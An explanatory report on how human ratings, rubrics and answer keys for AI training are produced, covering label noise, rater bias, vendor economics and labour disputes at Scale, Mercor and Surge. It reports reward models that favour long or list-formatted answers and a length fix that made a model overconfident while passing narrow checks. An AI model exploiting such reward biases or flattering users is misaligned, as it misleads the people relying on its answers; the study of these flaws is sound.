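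Breaking a judgement into criteria does not by itself make it reliable. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports that people scoring students' written answers reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and only 5 of 31 in economics. The same raters agreed better on overall scores. Agreement is better when a criterion has a definite answer. A lab could raise agreement by buying only criteria of that kind, but its rubrics would then be less valid because they would leave out tone, judgement and anything else that is hard to define.

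Sometimes a lab can gain validity without losing much agreement. People seeking emotional support may prefer an answer that does them little good, so *What Users Cannot See* (2026) does not rely only on users' preferences. Clinically trained experts rated qualities such as how much an answer soothes the user or helps them see the problem differently. Agreement between the experts, measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.80 for the first quality and 0.69 for the second.

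### Random errors

A rater who misclicks or loses concentration makes random errors, which favour neither answer. Suppose 80% of people truly prefer answer A to answer B, and raters record the wrong choice 20% of the time. Correct votes from people who prefer A then make up 64% of all votes (0.8 × 0.8), and mistaken votes from people who prefer B add 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so A's recorded share is 68%.

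In the Bradley-Terry formula, an 80% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.39 between the two scores, and a 68% preference to a gap of 0.75. The errors cut the gap to about half, but A still scores higher, as it would at any error rate below 50%. With more data, the measured share for A gets closer to 68%, typically falling within five points of it in 100 comparisons and within half a point in 10,000. A lab that knew the error rate could calculate the true 80% from the measured share.

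Smaller gaps still reduce how much the model learns, because the penalty for drifting from the original model then counts for more. The lab can lower the penalty to compensate, but only partly, because large gaps shrink the most. For example, a 95% preference appears in the data as 77% and loses almost 60% of its gap.

Wu tested this by training reward models on a public set of comparisons after flipping up to half of the labels. For a model with 86 million weights, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were wrong; for one with 2 billion, it halved at 33%. The arithmetic above, in which a 20% error rate roughly halves the gap, falls between these results. Labs usually check instead how often the reward model scores the preferred answer higher, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped.

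The damage showed up when Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the training labels were flipped, the model's picks were no better than random, as judged by the reward model trained on clean labels. Yet the damaged model gave its picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from. Flipping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the same number on clear pairs left it largely intact. Real raters presumably err most on close pairs, so experiments with random flips may understate the harm. Wu's models are small, though, and the paper has a single author.

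*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a milder effect when it replaced some labels with arbitrary ones. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 0.843 with clean labels to 0.804 with a quarter of them arbitrary and 0.757 with half. The two experiments' results differ partly because an arbitrary label is sometimes right by luck, whereas flipping half of all labels leaves no information about which answer was better.

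### Systematic errors

Systematic errors push ratings in a consistent direction. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters choose the longer one 60% of the time because it looks more thorough. The reward model learns to score the longer answer 0.41 higher, although the true gap is zero. With 100 comparisons, the lab might attribute the 60% to chance, but with 10,000 it would be nearly certain that the preference was real, even though it has nothing to do with quality.

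Real data has such patterns. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons used to train popular reward models. When only one of the two answers was laid out as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to change one feature while keeping the rest roughly the same. The preference models they tested chose the list version 89.5% of the time, so training seems to have strengthened a preference already in the data.

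Part of that 65.5% may be justified, since lists are often easier to read, but it's impossible to tell which part from the choices alone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, however many the lab collects.

People's bias toward longer answers may be fairly small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that they choose longer answers consistently but only slightly more often. Reward models vary much more. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem over an incorrect one. DeBERTa, one such model, succeeded 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 49.5% when it was short. A model from the research institute AllenAI did better with short correct solutions (81.2%) than with wordy ones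 (56.2%).

Subtracting points for length is the obvious remedy, but it can cause other problems. When Lamparth and colleagues did this while training a model with 3 billion weights, its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and made more errors on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a lab that checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the fix had worked. The researchers also found that none of 30 published attempts to remove such biases provided enough evidence to rule out replacing the old bias with a new one.

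Methods designed for random errors can also backfire when the errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels so that shorter answers tended to win. Once 20% of the labels were flipped this way, a training method built to tolerate wrong labels did worse than the ordinary method it was meant to improve.

### Wrong answers in the key

Some reinforcement learning tasks come with a reference answer, and the model earns a reward for matching it. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mathematics model with 7 billion weights on answer keys with increasing shares of wrong answers. Compared with training on a clean key, accuracy was 1.5% lower when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8% lower when all of them were. Zhu and Kang also checked the key from one of the earlier studies that had found little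 harm from training on only wrong answers. At least 16% of that key's "wrong" answers were correct.

The next experiment used mistakes that people had really made. A check of 600 tasks from a public dataset of questions paired with database queries found errors in 372 of them, or 62%. Five models trained on the original tasks were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on a corrected version.

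*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The researchers added random errors to the rewards, crediting 10% of wrong answers and denying credit to 20% of right ones. Two mathematical corrections brought the trained models' performance close to that of models trained without errors. The kind of error probably explains the difference. Random errors largely cancel out over many attempts, but a wrong answer in the key rewards the same mistake every time the task comes up. Zhu and Kang tried one of the two corrections on their own data and found no consistent improvement. Labs that buy tasks with reference answers therefore have a strong reason to pay for having the key checked.

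### Checking the work

Quality depends first on clear instructions. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis that found at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an unclear rating scale, in 77% of the guidelines that language researchers had given to human raters. Better instructions can raise accuracy and validity as well as agreement, if the person writing them knows what the lab wants.

Vendors also plant questions with known answers among the real ones. This measures accuracy directly, but only for tasks where an answer is known, and it takes many questions to judge one person. A rater who is right 80% of the time will often score between 70% and 90% on 20 planted questions, so a short test cannot reliably separate good raters from very good ones. The method also fails if raters learn to recognise the planted questions, which they have some incentive to do.

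Majority voting can be used without an answer key. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is right 89.6% of the time, at three times the cost of one rater. But if all three get the same tasks wrong, the vote is no more accurate than a single rater. On a trick question that each rater has only a 40% chance of getting right, the majority is right 35% of the time.

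A majority vote also discards the size of the majority, which is useful information. *ResponseRank* (2025) used four ratings per comparison and treated stronger agreement among them as a sign of a stronger preference. The resulting reward model needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match the score of an ordinary one.

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight raters by how reliable they seem, again without an answer key. Their method estimates separate error rates for each rater, such as how often that person marks a criterion as met when it is not. It first treats the majority vote as the true answer and counts each rater's errors against it. It then re-estimates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

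Suppose the method estimates that one rater is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first rater marks a criterion as met, and the other two mark it as not met. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the criterion is met are (0.95/0.05) × (0.40/0.60)² = 8.4 to 1, a probability of 89%. The method therefore counts the criterion as met, whereas a majority vote would count it as not met.

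The method needs raters whose tasks overlap, and its basic form assumes that their errors are independent. If most raters share a bias, it treats their agreement as evidence of skill and gives a lower score to the one who is right. It would therefore probably have given the trainee linguists fairly high scores.

In second review, another person checks the finished work and can correct it. Each task in GDPval had at least three human reviews, and five on average, by people who had passed an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Zhu and Kang had one researcher correct each database task and a second verify the correction. Second review suits rubrics and reference answers, where a reviewer can follow the reasoning. It is a poor measure of reliability, because the reviewer has already seen the first person's answer, and Wu's experiment suggests that people readily accept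 what they are shown.

### What expertise adds

A lab gains little from raters who know less than its current models. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human judgements can still improve them. Giving people better tools also helps. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, compares ways of labelling preferences. On one measure of agreement, a language model alone reached 75%, people alone 81%, and a model guided by people and by retrieved examples 93%. The order was the same on the paper's other measure.

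The evidence on expert rubrics is thinner. In *Autorubric* (2026), training a small model on criteria curated by experts raised its average score from 0.756 to 0.795 on 81 prompts. The researchers used those same prompts to pick the best version, which inflates the result, and they did not train a comparison model on criteria from non-experts. *RUBAS* (2026) compared AI agent safety rubrics on 200 tasks and found that the ones people had revised were generally stricter than the ones models wrote. This suggests that human reviewers tighten criteria that would let weak answers through.

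For creative and other open-ended writing, *Writer-R1* (2026) found no such advantage for human-curated rubrics. Three language models revised their texts using either those rubrics or ones generated by a small model with 4 billion weights. With the machine-made rubrics, one model's overall score was the same and the other two scored about 0.02 to 0.03 higher. Writing may be an easy case, since a model can learn what good prose looks like from the vast amount of text it was trained on. In medicine or law, a rubric can omit a fact that only a practitioner would think to check.

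## Why quality varies and buyers cannot easily see it

A lab that buys a rubric that omits an important fact may never find out, because it usually hires outside experts for knowledge that its own staff lack. Labs cannot fully judge data before paying for it, and some faults stay hidden even after training. Economists have studied markets with this problem since the 1960s, and their models suggest it could harm the trade in human data, because a vendor that cuts corners can undercut a careful one with work that looks the same.

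### Judging data before paying for it

A buyer has to see data to judge it, but can then copy it. This verification paradox is a version of the information paradox that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Pilots ease the problem for work made to order, but it is more serious when a vendor wants to sell one finished dataset to several labs. Even then, the vendor could show a small sample, or run the lab's model on the tasks and send back only the scores.

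Free access does not solve the problem either. Zhu and Kang used public database tasks, yet most of those checked contained errors. Finding such errors takes an expert's time, which costs money even when the data is public.

A lab cannot detect some properties of data by reading it, even closely. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give the example of legal rights, since a text doesn't show whether the seller had permission to sell it. A finished task also doesn't show who did it. Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor* quotes a former employee's account of a project for Anthropic that needed PhD-level computer scientists. The 23-year-old manager allegedly had his father do most of it. Mercor accused the manager of embezzlement over payments to relatives and fired him. He declined to comment. A Mercor spokeswoman said the founders had not known that staff were paying contractors through Venmo and recording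 the payments as special bonuses. The father was reportedly an expert, so the work may have been good, but Anthropic could not have learned from the tasks alone that one person had done most of them.

### Faults that show late or never

A buyer can judge a shirt's colour in the shop and a restaurant's cooking after the meal, but some purchases remain hard to judge even afterwards. A driver whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether the mechanic needed to replace the gearbox. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni called such purchases credence goods, because the buyer has to take the seller's word.

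Whether data is a credence good depends on the fault. If the doctor writing the blood-thinner rubric submitted gibberish, the lab would notice as soon as it read the task. If the rubric gave points for recommending aspirin, the trained model might start recommending it, and the lab could catch that in testing. But if the rubric left out the danger signs, the model might mention them less often, and a lab whose own tests also left them out would see nothing wrong.

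Isolating one vendor's contribution is also hard because a lab can train on data from several vendors at once. The lab could train one version of the model with a vendor's batch and one without, then compare their scores. But if each version gets about half of 1,000 test questions right, luck could easily shift the gap between them by two percentage points, so the lab would struggle to detect a batch that lowered the score by one point. More questions and more training runs would make the comparison more precise, but they cost money.

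A lab can therefore find many faults if it pays to look for them. If a second doctor spends two hours checking each $1,500 task at $100 an hour, the price rises by $200, or 13%. Labs already spend a good deal on managing their purchases. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by a research engineer who writes as circe, puts the salaries of the staff who arrange data contracts at over $300,000 a year.

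### How careless vendors could win

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*, shows what can happen when buyers cannot see quality. In the hypothetical order of medical tasks, the doctor earned $1,000 per task. Suppose another vendor pays $400 for a hasty version. A careful task is worth $1,600 to the lab and a hasty one $500, but the lab cannot tell them apart. If 40% of the tasks on offer are careful, the average task is worth

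0.4 × $1,600 + 0.6 × $500 = $940

The lab will not pay more than $940, which does not cover the careful vendor's payment to the doctor. The careful vendor leaves, only hasty tasks remain, and the price falls to $500 or less. Both sides lose, because the lab would gladly have paid $1,500 for a task it knew to be careful. Careful vendors can stay in business if careful tasks make up more than about 45% of the supply, because the average task is then worth over $1,000.

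A vendor chooses how careful to be with each order, unlike the owner of a used car, whose quality is already fixed when it goes on sale. At a price of $1,500 per task, hasty work on all 2,000 tasks would add $1.2 million to the vendor's profit. The main restraint is the hope of further orders. If each careful order earns $1 million after the doctors' pay and the vendor expects five more, losing the customer would cost it $5 million. Haste would then be profitable only if the chance of losing the customer were below 24%. Inspection usually has a better chance than that of catching obvious faults. If 5% of a batch is gibberish, a random sample of 50 tasks has a 92% chance of including some of it. Inspection is probably much less likely to catch a missing criterion in a rubric.

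Reputation could help too, but it spreads slowly when contracts are private and a lab gains little by telling rivals which supplier is good. Grain traders once had constant disputes about quality, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that official grades and standard contracts brought order to that market. Data is harder to grade than grain because its value depends on what the buyer already has. For example, a thousand cardiology tasks are worth little to a lab whose model already handles cardiology well.

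OpenAI's dealings with Scale suggest that repeat buying imposes some discipline on suppliers. ForkLog's *OpenAI Ends Partnership with Scale AI Following Meta Deal* reports OpenAI saying it had begun to reduce its reliance on Scale before the Meta deal because it wanted other suppliers for more complex models. Johnivan (2025) reports the same explanation in *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta*. This is OpenAI's own account, though, and may have been a tactful way to leave a vendor that Meta, a competitor, now partly owned.

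### Scale's work for Google and Meta

The most detailed public account of poor work at a large vendor concerns Scale. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a June 2025 Inc. magazine report based on Scale's internal documents. Scale was supposed to staff its Bulba Experts programme, which trained Google's AI systems, with authorities in their fields. But for about eleven months between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by chatbots.

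Former workers told Inc. that many spammers still got paid. One, who had managed a queue for approving contributors' work at Remotasks, said customers sometimes required particular degrees but nobody checked whether workers had them. The team that assigned workers to projects once sent 800 spammers to this manager's queue, and there were too few reviewers to track them down. Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

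The documents show that bad work entered Scale's system, but not how much reached Google or how it affected Google's models. Google kept buying from Scale for more than a year after the period in question and stopped only after the Meta deal. It may have kept buying because Scale caught the spam in time, as Scale claims, or because Google could not see the problem. Continued orders are therefore weak evidence of quality for a credence good.

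Later in 2025, news reports said that people inside Meta, by then Scale's largest shareholder, had complained that Scale's data was poor. Meta disputed the complaints. The critics had used the data, so their complaints are more informative than a competitor's would be, but they were anonymous and published no measurements. Meta was also buying from Mercor that autumn, which is consistent with dissatisfaction, but a large lab might well use several vendors anyway.

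### How vendors judge their workers

Vendors have trouble judging the quality of their workers, much as labs have trouble judging vendors. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets in which Scale labelled contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Other files named people it had "mistakenly banned". Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly. A customer would find such lists useful, but the mistaken bans suggest that Scale's judgements were not always reliable.

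When Scale could not identify the spammers one by one, it sometimes tried to exclude whole countries. According to Landymore, its memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Careful workers there could lose their jobs because Scale could not tell them from careless ones, which resembles Akerlof's market. The exclusions did not reliably keep out spammers either, because some whom Scale caught came back by disguising their location.

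Vendors also remove individual accounts. circe describes a friend, R, a mathematics student who wrote problems for Scale's Outlier platform until it deactivated his account. Outlier told him it could not give details of the violation. Removing bad workers protects quality, but if the vendor does not explain its decisions, workers cannot correct its mistakes, and those who remain cannot learn what to avoid.

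Much of the screening happens before anyone does paid work. Applicants typically have a video interview with an AI avatar. The Turkish news site bianet reports that these systems analyse the technical depth of an answer and the speaker's pace, pronunciation and use of filler words. Some applicants with doctorates said they could see no pattern in who got hired. Fluent speech is probably a poor guide to whether someone will check a dosage when working late at night, and judging applicants on it could disadvantage good experts whose first language isn't English.

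Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants. That rate reflects how many people apply for each place, but it doesn't measure how well the interview picks among them, since choosing at random could produce the same rate. To show that the interview works, Mercor would have to compare interview scores with the quality of people's later work, including work by some applicants it would normally have rejected.

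Five applicants and workers have sued Mercor over its interviews, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach*. They are suing under an Illinois law that requires employers to explain how AI analyses a video interview and to get the applicant's consent.

### Paying for speed

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. In data work, speed is easy to measure and care is hard. Workers have limited time and energy, so a reward for speed draws effort away from care. In the simplest version of the model, the best bonus for speed is

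bonus = S - kC

Here S is the value to the employer of one more unit of speed, C is the value of one more unit of care, and k is how many units of care workers give up for each extra unit of speed. Suppose one more task per hour is worth $30, and a worker has to skip two checks to fit it in. If each check is worth $10, the best bonus is $10, a third of what speed alone would justify. If each check is worth $20, the best bonus is -$10. The vendor should then pay people to slow down or, more practically, pay a flat hourly rate and stop counting tasks. In the full model, the bonus also shrinks if workers dislike uncertain pay. A flat rate works only if people take some care without being rewarded for it. Holmström and Milgrom assume they do, which seems reasonable for most professionals.

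Many vendors advertise hourly rates, but time limits can make them work like pay per task and reward workers for submitting unchecked work. A worker earning $50 an hour might reach a task's 30-minute limit and still need five minutes to check a source. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that Chloe Agape, who worked for Scale in New York, alleged in a May 2025 lawsuit that the company did not pay for time beyond a task's limit. Under that rule, the worker would check the source unpaid. Clarkson Law Firm, which is suing both Scale and Surge, reports in *AI Taskers and Trainers* that its clients described a harsher rule, under which a task that ran over the limit paid nothing. The five-minute check would then cost the worker the $25 earned for the first 30 minutes.

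Outlier's rates may have had a similar effect on reviewing. R earned $50 an hour for writing mathematics problems but $25 for reviewing other people's, and reviews made up half of his assignments. He earned nothing for a problem that the model solved quickly, which encourages workers to find problems that are hard for the model. It may also encourage them to write ambiguous problems or wrong reference answers, since a model will seem to fail those too, and the reviewers who should catch them earn half the writing rate. circe does not report that this happened, and R said he enjoyed looking for problems the model could not solve.

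Monitoring software mostly adds to the pressure to work quickly. In a suit filed in December 2024, Steve McKinney alleged that Scale's software took periodic screenshots of contractors' computers and that the company docked their pay when tasks ran longer than its estimates. Screenshots can show that a doctor has a rubric open, but not whether the doctor has thought about what it is missing.

Competition for tasks can have the same effect. A communications specialist whom bianet calls Victoria joined a project for a leading lab through one of these companies. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and the vendor withheld pay for work that ran over. The number of workers then tripled, and new tasks disappeared within seconds. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. When tasks are this scarce, they go to whoever clicks first, who may not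 be the best person for them. Victoria also said that team leaders rarely answered questions about broken tasks or changing guidelines, so workers had to guess what the client wanted.

Projects can also end suddenly. On 11 November 2025, Mercor told the people working on Musen, a project for Meta, that it was closing because its scope had changed. Futurism's *Short Changed* says that Musen had employed about 5,000 people at its peak and that contractors had expected it to continue at least until the end of the year. Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, reports that Mercor soon offered the workers places on another project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. The offer emails justified the lower rate by promising steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours. According to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands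 of workers*, Mercor called the reported information inaccurate without saying which parts, and stressed that the work was temporary.

Experienced people might refuse the lower rate, and those who expect a project to end suddenly have less reason to study its instructions. These conditions are reasonably well documented, at least in workers' testimony. But nobody in these accounts compared the quality of the work before and after a pay cut or a new time limit, so the harm to the data remains an inference from Holmström and Milgrom's model.

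### Lawsuits over employment status

Scale, Surge and Mercor face or have faced lawsuits from workers who say they were employees, not contractors. In California, a company that calls someone an independent contractor has to prove that the person works free of its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. Employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime and paid training time.

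| Vendor | Filed | Main claims | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | December 2024, California | Misclassification and unpaid wages (McKinney) | $12.5 million settlement with preliminary court approval; Scale denies liability |
| Surge AI | May 2025, California | Misclassification, unpaid training and overtime | No public ruling or settlement by November 2026 |
| Mercor | May 2026, federal court in Texas | Misclassification of more than 30,000 workers | Mercor asked the judge in June 2026 to send the case to arbitration |

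The Scale settlement covers people who worked for the company in California between December 2020 and February 2026, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. Agape sued separately. On the day she filed, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale that had begun under the previous administration. Scale said then that contributors' feedback was overwhelmingly positive and that it would defend itself against inaccurate claims. Suits over the status of AI trainers were still pending in a California state court in July 2026, according to Kaufman Dolowich's *Hidden Workforce* (2026).

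The claims against Surge come from Clarkson Law Firm's *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action*, which gives the workers' side. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports the figure of 30,000 workers at Mercor, which is also an allegation. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) describes Mercor's request for arbitration. If the court grants it, a private arbitrator will decide the dispute and the public may learn little about Mercor's practices. Mercor also faces at least seven class actions over a data breach in March 2026, but those mainly concern personal information.

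Employment status could affect quality through training and supervision. A vendor that trains workers thoroughly and tells them how to do the work should get more consistent data. But doing so weakens its claim that it doesn't control them, so it may train them less. If the training is unpaid, as plaintiffs allege it was at Surge, workers have a reason to rush it. Holmström and Milgrom's model favours employment here, because a steady wage and close supervision suit work whose quality is hard to measure. However, none of the lawsuits is an attempt to show that contractors produce worse data than employees.

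### Whether higher pay and selective hiring help

Vendors argue that they can avoid these problems by paying well and choosing people carefully. Good pay attracts people with better alternatives and makes a job worth keeping. Economists call a wage set above the market rate for this purpose an efficiency wage. Suppose a project pays $20 an hour more than a worker could earn elsewhere, for 20 hours a week. A worker who expects it to last 50 weeks would lose $20,000 if the vendor removed them for careless work. With only two weeks left, the loss would be $800. Sudden closures like Musen's therefore undermine the incentive high pay is meant to create.

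Some people earn well from this work. The journalist Josh Dzieza, quoted by Longreads, spoke to a playwright making $10,000 a month. But high pay attracts impostors as well as experts, and the Inc. report suggests that asking for degrees achieves little if nobody verifies them. According to bianet, the Russian company Yandex pays experts much less than Mercor or Outlier but provides steadier work and better human team leaders. This comparison covers working conditions and doesn't measure data quality.

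The strongest evidence that does not come from vendors is the HealthBench study, which traced little of the doctors' disagreement to careless individuals and found more disagreement where prompts were unclear. Among people who are already qualified, clearer tasks may therefore improve consistency more than stricter selection. Stricter selection could still matter a great deal if it screens out people who lied about having a degree.

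Mercor's rapid growth shows that labs want what it sells. But buyers cannot easily judge the quality of this work even after they receive it, so it can sell well even if it is poor. A lab could test the vendors' claim about quality by randomly assigning the same tasks to experts on two pay rates, with and without a time limit. Other experts would then check the work without knowing how the vendor had paid for it.

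## Whose preferences the ratings record

Better pay and more time can make raters more careful, but careful raters still disagree. Their choices also depend on what the lab or vendor tells them to look for.

Suppose a user sends a chatbot a poem and asks for its opinion. Answer A praises the poem, and answer B points out that the last verse is weak. A rater who likes encouragement picks A, and one who likes frank criticism picks B. If the vendor tells both raters to mark down undeserved praise, the first should switch to B. A rating therefore depends on the answers, the rater's taste and the vendor's instructions. The reward model usually gets only the prompt, the two answers and the choice, so it treats the rater's taste and the vendor's instructions as if they were qualities of the answer.

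### Preferences and rules

A lab can ask raters which answer they would rather receive, or which answer better follows the lab's rules. When it asks for a preference, disagreement shows that people want different things. The lab then needs raters who resemble its users, and it loses information if it removes those with unusual preferences.

When the lab asks raters to apply a rule, disagreement usually means that someone made a mistake or that the rule is unclear. The lab then needs raters who know the rules and the subject, whether or not they resemble the public. A cardiologist is qualified to check advice about chest pain against a rubric, but their preference for short answers should count no more than a patient's. Agreement statistics are useful for measuring how well raters follow rules, but when raters are asked for their preferences, these statistics treat honest differences in taste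 as errors.

Real projects mix written rules with the rater's own judgement. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked instructions for some of the hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, and then rates and critiques several answers. The ratings run from 1 to 7, according to a summary of the investigation in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*. Contractors have to mark down mechanical prose, unsuitable emoji, excessive praise, and any suggestion that ChatGPT has human feelings or experiences. But one guide also asks for a style that is "appropriately warm", and each contractor has to decide how much warmth is appropriate.

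A North American contractor who earned more than $50 an hour said the guidelines changed often and some requirements were hard to reconcile. Ratings from different months may therefore reflect different rules. A lab that pools them without noting which version of the guidelines applied could mistake a change in the guidelines for a disagreement between raters.

### How far groups of raters differ

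For a long time, public datasets of ratings contained little information about the raters. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) published what they believed was the first dataset to link ratings of chatbots to detailed surveys of the raters. In late 2023, 1,500 participants born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They rated the answers on a sliding scale, with no guidelines about what made an answer good.

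The models' rankings depended on where participants lived. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among people in Africa than it did overall, and LLaMA-7b ranked seven places lower among people in Asia. Some of this may be chance, since the rankings also varied between random samples of 100 participants. People also chose their own topics, so a model could do badly in a region because people there asked harder questions. The models are now obsolete, but it is still relevant that participants gave lower scores to answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". OpenAI's contractors, who have to mark down answers that claim human feelings, might well score the same phrases higher.

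A much larger study found that preferences differed more by age than by politics or ethnicity. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain each chat with two unnamed models at once and choose between them. Across 28 models, a model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

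These shifts probably overstate how much tastes differ, because many of the lower-ranked models had such close scores that a small change in votes could move them several places. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and has a commercial interest in the conclusion that samples should be representative.

Differences in people's values show more clearly when the answers they choose from express different values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected one answer to be balanced and two to express opposing values, such as a secular and a traditional outlook. Most people's choices averaged out near the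 balanced position, but every country had substantial minorities on each side.

The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and only 41% of participants' scores fell within the range the models covered. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. The 41% is approximate because GPT-4o classified the models' answers, and its accuracy was 80% to 91% on examples the researchers had labelled.

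Other evidence points to more agreement. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) draws on about 23,000 ratings, with ten people judging which action was preferable in each scenario. The share of choices that expressed a given personality trait was similar in every demographic group. This suggests that people's backgrounds matter less for ordinary conduct than for religion or tradition, although two groups with the same average can still choose differently in particular scenarios.

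None of these studies compared professions, although vendors increasingly recruit by profession. The HealthBench doctors differed little as individuals, but they were applying written criteria, so this result is weak evidence about whether doctors and patients would prefer the same answer.

The differences between groups matter more when the pool is small. Zhang and colleagues report that a public dataset Anthropic released in 2022 has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, or nearly 1,500 each. Their own dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, or about 65 each.

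### Who writes the rules

Sometimes the lab writes the rules. An internal Meta document of more than 200 pages defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for the company's staff and contractors, according to a Reuters report quoted by Willison (2025). Reuters found that the rules had allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children and to give false medical information. Careful raters would not have corrected those faults, because a rater who follows a bad rule passes it on to the model.

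Vendors also write rules. In July 2025, Inc. magazine reported on safety guidelines that Surge had last updated a year earlier. In examples summarised by Futurism, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people want to push an agenda, but it may tell a joke about gay people if the joke is not insulting. It should not answer a direct question about how to break into an office building, but it may explain in general terms how intruders avoid security. Many people would accept these decisions, but others would set different limits. Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and served only its internal research, so contractors may never have used it on a customer's model.

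A spreadsheet that Business Insider obtained the same month listed the websites that Surge's workers should use or avoid while helping to train Anthropic's Claude, according to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*. Workers could use Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but not The New York Times or Reddit. The bans may have had more to do with legal risk than with reliability. Anthropic said that it had not known about the spreadsheet and that the vendor had made it without Anthropic's involvement. If so, Surge made an editorial decision about Claude's training without Anthropic's knowledge. The spreadsheet alone doesn't show how many answers it influenced, or whether it changed Claude.

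### When 70% decide for everyone

Zhang and colleagues use the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" to show how preferences can conflict. Suppose answer A offers secular comfort and answer B offers religious comfort. In a pool of 1,000 raters, 700 slightly prefer A and 300 strongly prefer B. Each rater makes one choice, so A wins 70% of the comparisons. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model scores A higher by

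ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85

The reward model doesn't know who is asking, so it gives A the same lead for every user. Reinforcement learning then widens the majority's advantage. If the model was equally likely to give either answer beforehand, and training maximises the reward with its penalty for drifting, the final share of A is

share of A = 1/(1 + exp(-0.85/β))

With a penalty weight β of 1, the model gives answer A 70% of the time, matching the share of the pool that prefers it. With a weight of 0.1, it gives A more than 99.9% of the time, so the religious 30% almost never get the answer they want.

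The comparisons leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose the same raters had scored both answers from 0 to 100:

| Raters | Share of pool | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefer A | 70% | 60 | 55 |
| Strongly prefer B | 30% | 10 | 80 |
| Weighted average | | 45 | 62.5 |

B now wins clearly, although most people still prefer A. Kirk and colleagues used a sliding scale partly to capture this kind of difference, but they acknowledge that scores are harder to compare between people. One person may give 80 to an answer that another person likes just as much but scores at 60, so averages can give more weight to people who use the extremes of the scale.

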